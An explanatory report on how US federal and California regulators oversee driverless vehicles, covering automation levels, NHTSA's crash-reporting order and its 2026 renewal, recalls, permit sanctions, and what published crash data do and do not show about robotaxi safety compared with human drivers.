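# Incident reporting and enforcement for driverless vehicles in the United States, and what they imply for AI agents

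## Who controls a driverless car and who oversees it

A driverless vehicle is a car or truck that runs with no human at the controls. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. American traffic enforcement developed around a human driver, who can get a ticket, lose a licence and tell an officer what happened. A robotaxi has no such driver, and since 2021 federal and state agencies have been working out what to do instead, mostly one incident at a time. Their experience is also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools, accounts and websites to pursue a task over many steps, because an agent can also do damage at a step that no person is directing.

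Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides most US driverless service. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). By mid-November it was operating in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A Bloomberg breakdown of the fleet put more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only a few dozen in some of the newest markets (relayed by Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

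California therefore has over half the vehicles and an even larger share of the rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) discusses state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The national figure at the start of that month was a little over 500,000 a week, according to *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (MATR, 2026). Competitors are at an earlier stage. Tesla announced in September that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Amazon's Zoox was starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego.

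### Levels of automation and the missing driver

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a car gives only warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature handles both at once while a person watches the road. Level 3 systems do all the driving in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, but a person must take over when prompted. Level 4 systems also work only in limited conditions, but they don't need a person ready to take over. A Level 5 system would be able to drive itself everywhere.

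The important distinction for assigning blame is between Level 2 and Level 4. According to SAE's chart, reprinted in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a person using a Level 2 feature is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At Level 4, which the chart illustrates with a local driverless taxi, a person in the driver's seat is not driving. So if a car using a Level 2 feature runs a red light, an officer can ticket the human who should have been watching, but the people inside a Level 4 robotaxi that does the same are passengers and have done nothing wrong.

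SAE International's *Automated Driving* calls the SAE levels "technical rather than legal", and notes that one vehicle can operate at different levels depending on which feature is on. The same technology can also be used for both driverless cars and driver assistance. After General Motors gave up its Cruise robotaxi service, it kept using Cruise's work to improve Super Cruise, a driver assistance product for private cars, whose user remains the driver.

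The federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) both use levels of driving automation in their rules. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) and the January 2026 draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) define an automated driving system (ADS) as a system at Level 3, 4 or 5. Under the California draft, a system stays in this category even if the company puts an employee in the car to monitor it. The DMV also doesn't have to accept the company's own label. It may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage to decide what level a system has reached.

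The California text also defines a "driver" as the natural person who drives or physically controls an autonomous vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode. Under this definition, the vehicle has no driver while the ADS is driving.

### The companies and people behind an empty seat

Several parties may have contributed to what a driverless car did. Federal rules distinguish the manufacturer from the operator. NHTSA defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops, builds or imports vehicles or vehicle equipment. Equipment includes ADS software, so a software developer counts as a manufacturer even if it has never built a car. The operator is whoever runs the vehicle on public roads. One company can be both. Waymo, for example, buys vehicles such as Zeekr vans, fits them with its own computers and sensors (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), and runs a ride service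 with them. In Austin and Atlanta, riders book the cars through another company, Uber.

California's draft text defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology, as well as companies that control the installer or are controlled by it. The DMV issues its permits to manufacturers, so it has a company to hold accountable regardless of who made the car.

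People can also be involved remotely. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking, from somewhere other than the driver's seat. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, sets it a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a stable stop. If a delivery truck blocks the lane, for example, an assistant might confirm that the robotaxi can go around it, but the ADS still plans the manoeuvre and steers. A remote driver would do the steering, so there would again be a human whose driving an officer could fault. Responsibility is less clear with an assistant, whose bad advice could lead to a violation but who does not meet California's definition of a driver, because the car never left autonomous mode.

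California requires remote drivers and assistants to hold a valid driver's licence and to be able to immobilize the vehicle and follow instructions from first responders, according to the State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV confirmed to an Assembly committee that a foreign licence is enough, which allows companies to place the work outside the United States. California also bars taxi drivers from driving more than 12 hours in a day without a long break, but it has no equivalent limit for remote drivers of passenger cars.

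### Which agency can do what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, polices vehicle defects. It treats an ADS as vehicle equipment, so a company that writes driving software has the same basic duty as a brake manufacturer. It must keep its product free of defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, or recall it. NHTSA can also require companies to hand over information, and this power is the legal basis for its order on crash reporting.

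The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations. It cannot fine a company, order a recall or withdraw a permit, so its findings have practical effect only if a regulator, a legislature or the company acts on them.

States license human drivers, and California also decides at the state level whether a driverless service may run. Under the DMV's system, a company tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit, which it needs before offering a commercial service. The rules that California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require a company with light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and submit a safety case, a structured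 argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. In June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, but only six had ever received a permit to test without one.

Those rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, also changed what the DMV can do when something goes wrong. Previously its only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit. Now it can shrink a fleet, close off an area or type of road, limit hours or weather conditions, or require a person in the vehicle. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. Waymo has been under one such restriction, a ban on California freeways, since November 2026.

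A robotaxi company in California needs a second permission, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger transport. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes pilot programs, in which companies may carry passengers but not charge them, and deployment programs, in which they may collect fares. To enter a deployment program, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, and a driverless service must also submit a passenger safety plan. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the DMV's new rules did not change these requirements. The commission has been considering its own changes, and a commissioner circulated a proposed decision in September 2026.

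Two state regulators can push the same company in opposite directions. In August 2023 the CPUC approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise. Within days, Cruise vehicles had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV, which at that time could only suspend or revoke permits, instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Cities had less say than either agency. In January 2023, after a series of emergency calls about stalled and erratic vehicles, San Francisco's county transportation authority objected to Waymo's plans, but it could only write to the CPUC and ask it to refuse them.

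Police enforce traffic law on the street and can pull a driverless car over, but an ordinary moving violation requires a person who can be held responsible. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.

### Recalls when the repair is a software update

A recall is a legal process that does not require the car to be physically returned, although for most owners it means a letter and a trip to the dealer. Once a manufacturer determines that its product has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and the owners and repair the fault free of charge. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* explains that many recalls are voluntary, that others follow an NHTSA investigation, and that NHTSA can also order one through the courts. The manufacturer files a public report that describes the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that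 led to the decision, the remedy and the schedule. NHTSA then monitors the repair.

The remedy for a software defect may be an update that the company sends to the vehicles wirelessly. One early ADS recall covered only three vehicles. It followed a crash in California in October 2021, when a test vehicle belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the Assembly's paper, investigators found that tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic could make a diagnostic check wrongly indicate that the vehicle was not where it was supposed to be. The ADS shut itself off, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code straight away, and NHTSA accepted the correction as a sufficient remedy without requiring the company to take the vehicles off the road permanently.

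The DMV responded to the same crash much more harshly. It withdrew Pony.ai's permit, and when it let the company resume driving in late 2022, it required a safety driver. The state decides whether a company should be on the road while a recall deals with the fault in its product.

Robotaxi recalls also differ from ordinary ones in who receives the notice. With private cars, the manufacturer has to reach thousands of owners, and it has 60 days to tell them about a final remedy, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026). A robotaxi company that owns its fleet is itself the owner to be notified, and it may have updated every car before it files the recall. The filing is still worth having because it provides a public account of the defect and puts the fix under federal supervision, though it doesn't guarantee that the update works.

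### What a traffic ticket does

A ticket given to a human driver creates a record, costs the driver money, and moves them closer to losing their licence.

The California DMV's *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)* explains that a conviction for a violation involving safe driving adds points to the driver's record, usually one for something like speeding. Convictions in other states can count too. An officer who stops someone in Fresno does not need to know about an earlier stop in Nevada, because the driver's record can include both convictions. The fine is simpler. The person who chose to speed pays it, and it is large enough for most people to notice.

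California takes away a driver's licence in stages. The California DMV sends a warning letter to a driver who reaches two points in 12 months, four in 24 or six in 36. It then sends a notice of intent to suspend. The law presumes that a driver is negligent at four points in 12 months, six in 24 or eight in 36. The DMV's *CA's Neg-Op Treatment Program Evaluation System, 1976-1995* (2020) quotes this threshold. The driver can contest the action at a hearing.

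Ticketing the company would not reproduce any of this very well. The thresholds assume one person's driving, perhaps ten or fifteen thousand miles a year. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, roughly what two thousand ordinary motorists would cover in that time. Four violations in a year would be a bad record for a commuter but an excellent one for a fleet that size. A violation count therefore has to be divided by exposure, the amount of driving done, before it is much use as a measure of safety. A fine that hurts a motorist also means little to a company that has just borrowed $5 billion. Suspension, by contrast, can be too severe, because the same ADS drives every car and suspending its permission takes the whole fleet off the road. By June 2026 the DMV had done this to only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise.

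## The federal order that makes companies report crashes

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required companies that build or run automated vehicles in the United States to report many of their crashes to the agency. NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the current version took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers driverless vehicles and cars with Level 2 driver assistance, but it requires more reports about vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS).

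NHTSA already had a reporting system when it issued the order, but it was of little use for new driving software. NHTSA's 2026 filing, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, describes the gaps. Manufacturers reported only once a quarter and had to report a death only if somebody had already claimed or alleged a defect. Their reports did not identify which vehicles had an ADS or a Level 2 system. Companies that operated driverless vehicles but did not make them generally had no duty to report. NHTSA wanted to hear about crashes while the evidence was still available, so it could decide which ones to investigate for possible defects.

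### Who has to report

NHTSA can demand information by "general or special order". It chose this route instead of writing a regulation, which would normally have meant publishing a proposal and considering comments before anyone had to report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) notes that companies were already running prototypes on public roads. The duty to report began ten days after a company received the order.

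An order has the disadvantage of binding only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. This one covered 108 companies at the start, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. The list includes carmakers such as Ford and Honda, developers of driverless trucks and shuttles, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. A start-up that isn't on the list has no duty to report until NHTSA adds it. Private owners and drivers never have to report under the order.

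Since 2025, when several listed companies share responsibility for a vehicle, only one of them has had to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. Each company still has to make sure that someone has reported it.

### How the order defines a crash, engagement and notice

The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The reporting company's vehicle can be involved without hitting anything, if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. For example, a robotaxi is involved in a crash if it brakes for no reason and the van behind it swerves into a lamp post.

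The order covers a crash only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A failed attempt to turn the system on during that time also counts. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because the software handed back control, or a person took the wheel, just before the impact.

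The deadline for a report runs from the day the company has notice of the crash, which may be later than the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, such as vehicle data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. Unverified information counts, so a company can't put off reporting by investigating first. But the definition doesn't require a company to look for crashes. This matters less for a robotaxi company, which monitors its own fleet, than for a carmaker whose vehicles belong to private customers.

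### Five-day and monthly reports

A company has five calendar days to report a crash if any of the following happened:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for medical treatment;
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing away, if the crash involved an ADS vehicle.

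It doesn't matter which vehicle's air bag deployed, which vehicle needed a tow, or whether the injured person was in the automated vehicle.

Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, which only companies with ADS vehicles have to file. It is due on the 15th of the month after the company learns of the crash, so a company that learns of one on March 1 has 45 days. The report covers only crashes that caused property damage. A company must report any such crash if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Otherwise, it must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

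The last condition filters out many cases in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi, and it can filter out some injuries too. Suppose a car taps a waiting robotaxi from behind, causing $600 of damage, and the passenger goes home with a sore neck. The company doesn't have to report the crash, because nobody went to hospital, the damage is below the threshold and the robotaxi didn't strike anything. Under the order, an injury in such a crash counts only if someone is taken to hospital, although NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting programme, gives the impression that companies must report any injury.

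The monthly report applies only to ADS vehicles, so a company has to classify its system correctly. Companies have mislabelled Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

Three invented events show how the rules work. In the first, a robotaxi brushes a cyclist while overtaking, and the cyclist bruises an elbow but rides off. Because the robotaxi struck a vulnerable road user and caused an injury, the company must report the crash within five days of learning about it, even though nobody needed a hospital. If the cyclist is unhurt, the bicycle is undamaged and nobody claims otherwise, the contact is not a crash under the order's definition, and the company doesn't have to report it.

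In the second event, a robotaxi scrapes a bollard as it leaves a car park, and the repair will cost $300. The company must include the crash in its monthly report, even though the sum is small, because the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved. If a car using Level 2 driver assistance had scraped the same bollard, its manufacturer would not have had to report it.

In the third, a robotaxi runs a red light at a busy junction without hitting anything. The company has nothing to report because there was no crash, even if several drivers had to brake hard and a police officer saw it all. If one of those drivers had swerved into a parked car, the robotaxi would have contributed to a crash, and the company would probably have had to report it. The duty to report therefore depends on whether other people avoid a collision, even though the robotaxi breaks the same law either way.

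NHTSA can still investigate a red-light violation as a possible defect, because its powers are not limited to crashes. But it has to learn of the violation some other way, such as from a complaint or a news report.

### Updates, confidential fields and penalties

A company with incomplete information must still file what it has by the deadline and explain what is missing. If it later receives materially new or different information about a crash covered by a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. An update is required only for changes to certain fields, including the severity of the injuries, whether the system was engaged, how the vehicle was moving before the crash, and the written narrative. The update must be a complete report that makes sense without the earlier one.

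NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. A company may claim that information is confidential in only three fields:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work;
- the narrative.

For the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it wants to withhold. It must also send NHTSA's lawyers a separate request with supporting reasons, and they can turn it down. Even so, someone who knows that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, but can't see the narrative or whether the car was operating where it should have been, will find it hard to judge what went wrong.

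A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. A report 30 days late could cost about $836,000. A single late report would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum, so a company would come near it only by failing to report many crashes. NHTSA can also refer a company to the Department of Justice, which can sue to make it respond. The agency has penalised Cruise under the order for its reports on a crash in October 2023.

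### How the order changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA has made the order less demanding over time. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued that August, moved reporting to a new website and form but did not change the reporting criteria. Later amendments changed what companies had to report and how quickly.

| | 2021 version | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
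| Date of issue | June 29, 2021 | April 5, 2023 | April 24, 2025 |
| Death, hospital transport or vulnerable road user | One day, then an update at ten days | One day, then an update at ten days | Five days; a vehicle must have struck the vulnerable road user |
| Air bag deployment or tow-away only | One day | Five days | Five days; tow-aways count only for ADS vehicles |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if they meet the property damage conditions |
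| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report needed |
| Several companies responsible | Each reports | Each reports | One report is usually enough |

The five-day deadline first appeared in NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which took effect that May. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes it as a new category for less serious crashes. In 2025, NHTSA moved the most serious crashes into the same category.

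Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, and that hurried reports were more likely to be wrong. NHTSA agreed that the burden was too high, partly because its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. It also said that most companies contact the agency directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. This is a reasonable case for a longer deadline, but NHTSA's fastest source of information about a serious crash is now voluntary contact from the company.

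### The 2026 renewal and the dispute over burden

The current order expires on April 24, 2028, three years after it was issued. To collect the reports, NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get it before they make the public fill in forms. That approval also expires. OMB granted a six-month emergency approval on June 30, 2021, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). Its most recent known approval, on March 6, 2023, was for three years.

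NHTSA began the renewal process on March 4, 2026, by publishing *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The notice gave the public 60 days to comment on the reporting requirements and on NHTSA's estimate of how much work they involve. The agency received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. Most of the comments supported an extension but asked for changes.

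NHTSA estimated that companies would file 9,574 reports and updates a year and spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319 hours under the previous approval. It assumed that each report takes two hours of staff time: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. This would cost the industry about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $253 per report. NHTSA's filing with OMB contains contradictory figures. One passage puts the reduction at 30,220.5 hours, but the two totals differ by only 12,111. The draft wording for the form also gives the completion time as about 30 minutes, rather than two hours.

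The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA should have counted the crashes manufacturers have to check, not just the ones they report. A manufacturer has to check every crash it hears about to find out whether the order applies, and most of those checks never lead to a report. Under the older early warning rules, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. The number to check under the order will also grow as driver assistance spreads. By the alliance's figures, about a quarter of vehicles from the 2021 model year had Level 2 features, and about half of new 2025 models offered one common type.

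NHTSA stood by its estimate in May, replying that its figures were averages and that many reports were straightforward. That doesn't address the time spent on crashes that turn out not to be reportable, but the alliance did not show that this time was very large. Its figure of 18,000 includes vehicles without any driver assistance, and it did not say how long a check takes. If each check took 15 minutes, the checks would add 4,500 hours a year, a little under a quarter of NHTSA's total.

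The alliance also proposed several changes to the order:

- exempting Level 2 systems altogether;
- excluding minor property damage from the definition of a crash, and dropping the reports on ADS crashes with damage below $1,000;
- shortening the engagement window from 30 seconds to five;
- allowing five business days, instead of five calendar days, for the more serious crashes.

The five-second window comes from a United Nations regulation that the alliance described as the European standard. A car at 65 miles an hour travels less than 500 feet in that time. With this window, the order would no longer cover a crash that happened ten seconds after a driver took over from the system. The alliance borrowed only part of the clause it cited, which also requires manufacturers to notify the authorities "as soon as practical" and covers safety-critical occurrences, a broader term than crashes.

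NHTSA rejected all of these proposals. It said that reports about Level 2 crashes had informed many investigations, and that the 30-second window allows for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. In response to the proposal about weekends, it said that companies could file early.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and advocates for safety, supported renewing the order but wanted it to be stricter. It argued first that accounts of crashes on public roads should rarely, if ever, be confidential, though it accepted that some technical details are trade secrets.

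Its second concern was the definition of notice. The group cited a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data collection to send information about crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the investigators contacted it. Because the deadline runs from notice, a company can learn of a death weeks late and still report it on time. Consumer Reports proposed that any company technically able to receive data from its vehicles or monitor their performance should have a duty to identify and report crashes.

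NHTSA kept both rules. It said its definition of notice already covers information from any source, not just the vehicle. That is true, but in the Ford cases the company had no information from any source until long after the crashes. On confidentiality, NHTSA said federal law prevents it from releasing protected business information to anyone outside the agency, including state governments. A state regulator that wants to read a redacted narrative therefore has to get it from the company.

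NHTSA rejected other suggestions that would have widened the order. It declined to require reports of near misses, which would have included at least some red-light violations, because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to collect the number of miles each fleet had driven, though it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency described the order as an early warning system and said it was not designed for comparing companies' safety.

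Some commenters wanted an independent check on what companies report. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports, and that the agency already compares them with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. These comparisons can reveal a crash that a company left out, but they are less likely to expose a misleading account of a crash that only the company recorded.

State reporting rules were another point of disagreement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted a single national reporting system and a ban on separate state and local requirements. NHTSA renewed the order without changes. It also wants to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws, but for now it only encourages states to align their rules with its own.

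### Whether the paperwork approval lapsed

OMB's approval very probably lapsed in the spring of 2026, although the order itself remained in force. The approval was for three years from March 2023. NHTSA published its first notice two days before the third anniversary, and it had to allow 60 days for comments before submitting the request to OMB. It published its second notice, which said that the request would now go to OMB, on May 26.

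NHTSA also changed its description of the request, from an "extension" of a "currently approved" collection of information in March to a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one in May. It did not mention a lapse in either notice, and it still used the word "extension" in places in the supporting filing, but the dates make it very likely that the approval had lapsed.

A lapse would mainly affect penalties. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalise anyone for failing to comply with a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB control number. NHTSA stated this in the wording for its own form. A company that failed to report a crash during the gap would still have breached the order, but it would have a strong defence against the daily fine. NHTSA could still investigate the crash for a possible defect, because that power does not come from the order.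 The lapse also should not excuse a company that missed a deadline while the approval was still valid.

It is unclear whether OMB has since granted the reinstatement. If it has not, the most important federal reporting duty for driverless vehicles may be hard to enforce, even though the order does not expire until 2028.

### The plan for a permanent rule

NHTSA intends to replace the order with a regulation. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, an alert from the law firm Honigman, said the agency would publish a proposal in November, apparently of 2025. The expiry date the alert gave for the order, April 2026, came from the 2023 version, which NHTSA had replaced. In its notice of May 26, 2026, the agency was still only planning the rule and described what would happen "if" it published a proposal.

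A regulation could apply to every company that meets a definition, so a new developer would have to report without NHTSA first adding it to a list. It would not need renewing every three years, although NHTSA would still need OMB's approval for the paperwork. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation favours a regulation, arguing that a duty covering most new cars should go through a formal process in which the industry can comment on the rules themselves. NHTSA rejected many of the changes proposed in 2026, saying they would alter the order's scope, and suggested that commenters could raise such points again if it proposed a rule. If the agency does not finish a rule by April 2028, it will have to extend the order again or let the reporting duty end.

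## What the crash reports show and what they leave out

Companies have filed thousands of reports under the federal order, and NHTSA publishes them as downloadable spreadsheets. The reports are good evidence of how driverless vehicles crash but weaker evidence of how safe they are, because the order does not require companies to report miles driven and allows them to withhold their accounts of what happened.

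### Crash totals since 2021

By June 2026, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths since the order began, according to the California State Assembly's paper. The injuries were minor in 183 of those crashes and serious in seven. The paper also reports 927 crashes of all kinds in the previous 12 months. Since 2021, companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas, and fewer than 100 in any other state.

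More recent totals vary by source. In September 2026, Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a tracking site, listed 2,686 reports from 11 companies. It includes a report only if the vehicle's identification number matches a fleet that the site follows. In November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, gave totals of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox alone and 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes. The number of reports can exceed the number of crashes because, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, several reports may describe the same crash and the agency can't always match them.

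A team at NHTSA sorted out the duplicates for an earlier period, July 2021 to June 2025. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents the team's analysis of 1,493 separate crashes from that period. Cars and other light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of them.

| Year | Light-vehicle crashes | Share with no safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from July) | 65 | 5% |
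| 2022 | 148 | 14% |
| 2023 | 295 | 70% |
| 2024 | 495 | 84% |
| 2025 (to June) | 434 | 89% |

In most of these crashes, somebody else drove into the automated vehicle. Rear-end collisions made up 31% of the total, and the automated vehicle was in front in 97% of them. Another 21% were sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and the other vehicle nearly always struck the automated one. The third most common type was another vehicle reversing into the automated one. In about 60% of all crashes with the ADS engaged, the automated vehicle was stationary.

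These figures don't show who was to blame. A car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA investigated Cruise for inappropriate hard braking in 2023 and closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. But sudden braking can't explain most of the rear-end crashes in Wiacek's analysis. Of the vehicles without a safety driver that were hit from behind, 78% had already stopped and 9% were slowing down. Some may have stopped in a bad place. In about a quarter of the sideswipes in which another vehicle struck a driverless one, the driverless vehicle was picking up a passenger.

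Driverless vehicles also ran forward into something other than moving traffic in 106 crashes. Most of these crashes involved stationary or other objects, three involved parked vehicles, and 15 involved a pedestrian or an animal, which the analysis puts in a single category.

The analysis stops when the reporting rules changed. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report many of the minor collisions that other vehicles cause, which were probably a large part of the earlier total. Companies reported 434 light-vehicle crashes in the first half of 2025, a pace of 868 a year, and the Assembly's later figure is only slightly higher, at 927. Under the narrower rules, the number of crashes could have risen a good deal more than the number of reports.

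### Why a count is not a rate

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or even the number of vehicles they run, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. Suppose robotaxi companies file 900 crash reports in a year. That is nine reports per million miles if their vehicles drove 100 million miles, but 4.5 if they drove 200 million, and NHTSA's spreadsheets would look the same either way. NHTSA pointed out this limitation when it first released the data in 2022.

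It is hard to find mileage from another source that matches the crash reports. For example, dividing the 1,352 crashes reported in California by Waymo's 61.5 million miles there gives a meaningless rate of 22 crashes per million miles, because the crash count includes other companies' crashes and covers a longer period than the mileage.

Tesla's robotaxis show why crash counts need to be compared with mileage. Motorhead reported that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July 2026 to nine in August and six in September, and described this as a deterioration. But the fleet was also growing very quickly. Tesla had announced 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by late July, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September. On those figures, the rate fell by more than half, from about 24 reported crashes per million miles up to late July to about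 nine per million afterwards. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 24 crashes in total and the mileage is rounded, but the figures don't support the claim that the driverless service became less safe.

Even when the mileage figure is correct, the injury rate per mile depends partly on how many of those miles were driven empty. Waymo carried passengers for 32.3 million of its 61.5 million California miles. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so a fleet that drives many empty miles will have fewer injuries per mile even if it drives no better.

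### Comparisons with human drivers

The strongest independent comparison of robotaxi and human crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first had to deal with a mismatch in the records. Data on human crashes come from police reports, and drivers don't always call the police about minor crashes, whereas robotaxi companies must report some very small crashes to NHTSA.

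The researchers therefore read the companies' narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the crashes involving Level 4 vehicles definitely or possibly met this test. Comparing all the federal reports with police data would make the vehicles' crash rate look more than four times too high.

For Waymo's driverless vehicles, the researchers divided the crashes that met the test by miles driven and compared that rate with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the idea that robotaxis drive so unpredictably that other people often hit them from behind. The study's abstract gives these percentages without confidence intervals or the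 number of miles.

Sorting the crashes requires a lot of judgement, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, rightly complained that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. But the method probably makes Waymo look worse rather than better. The human total omits many crashes that a reasonable person would report but the people involved did not, while the researchers counted the equivalent Waymo crashes whether or not anyone had called the police.

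Differences in driving conditions could bias the result in either direction. Comparing the same areas helps, but human drivers and robotaxis don't use the same roads at the same times. The comparison is unfair to Waymo if people do more of their driving on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and unfair to human drivers if they drive more often in storms or on riskier roads that Waymo avoids. The human average also includes drunk, tired and newly qualified drivers. Beating that average is an achievement, since those drivers are on the road too, but it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, experienced driver.

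The study also relies on company data, since Waymo supplied some of the mileage and the companies wrote the crash narratives. Inaccurate mileage is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to produce a 68% gap where none existed. The narratives are a more serious weakness, because omitting a detail or understating the force of an impact could make a crash appear to fall below the threshold for calling the police.

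The size of the gap depends on the city. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reported that it was widest in Phoenix, while *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) reported that Austin was an exception to the institute's overall finding. An average across Waymo's older markets may not predict how it will do in the many new ones it has entered.

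Insurers want other evidence before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies thinks credible claims data are still missing. The association wants to know how often losses occur, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. A robotaxi could crash less often than a private car and still be expensive to insure if each crash destroys costly sensors.

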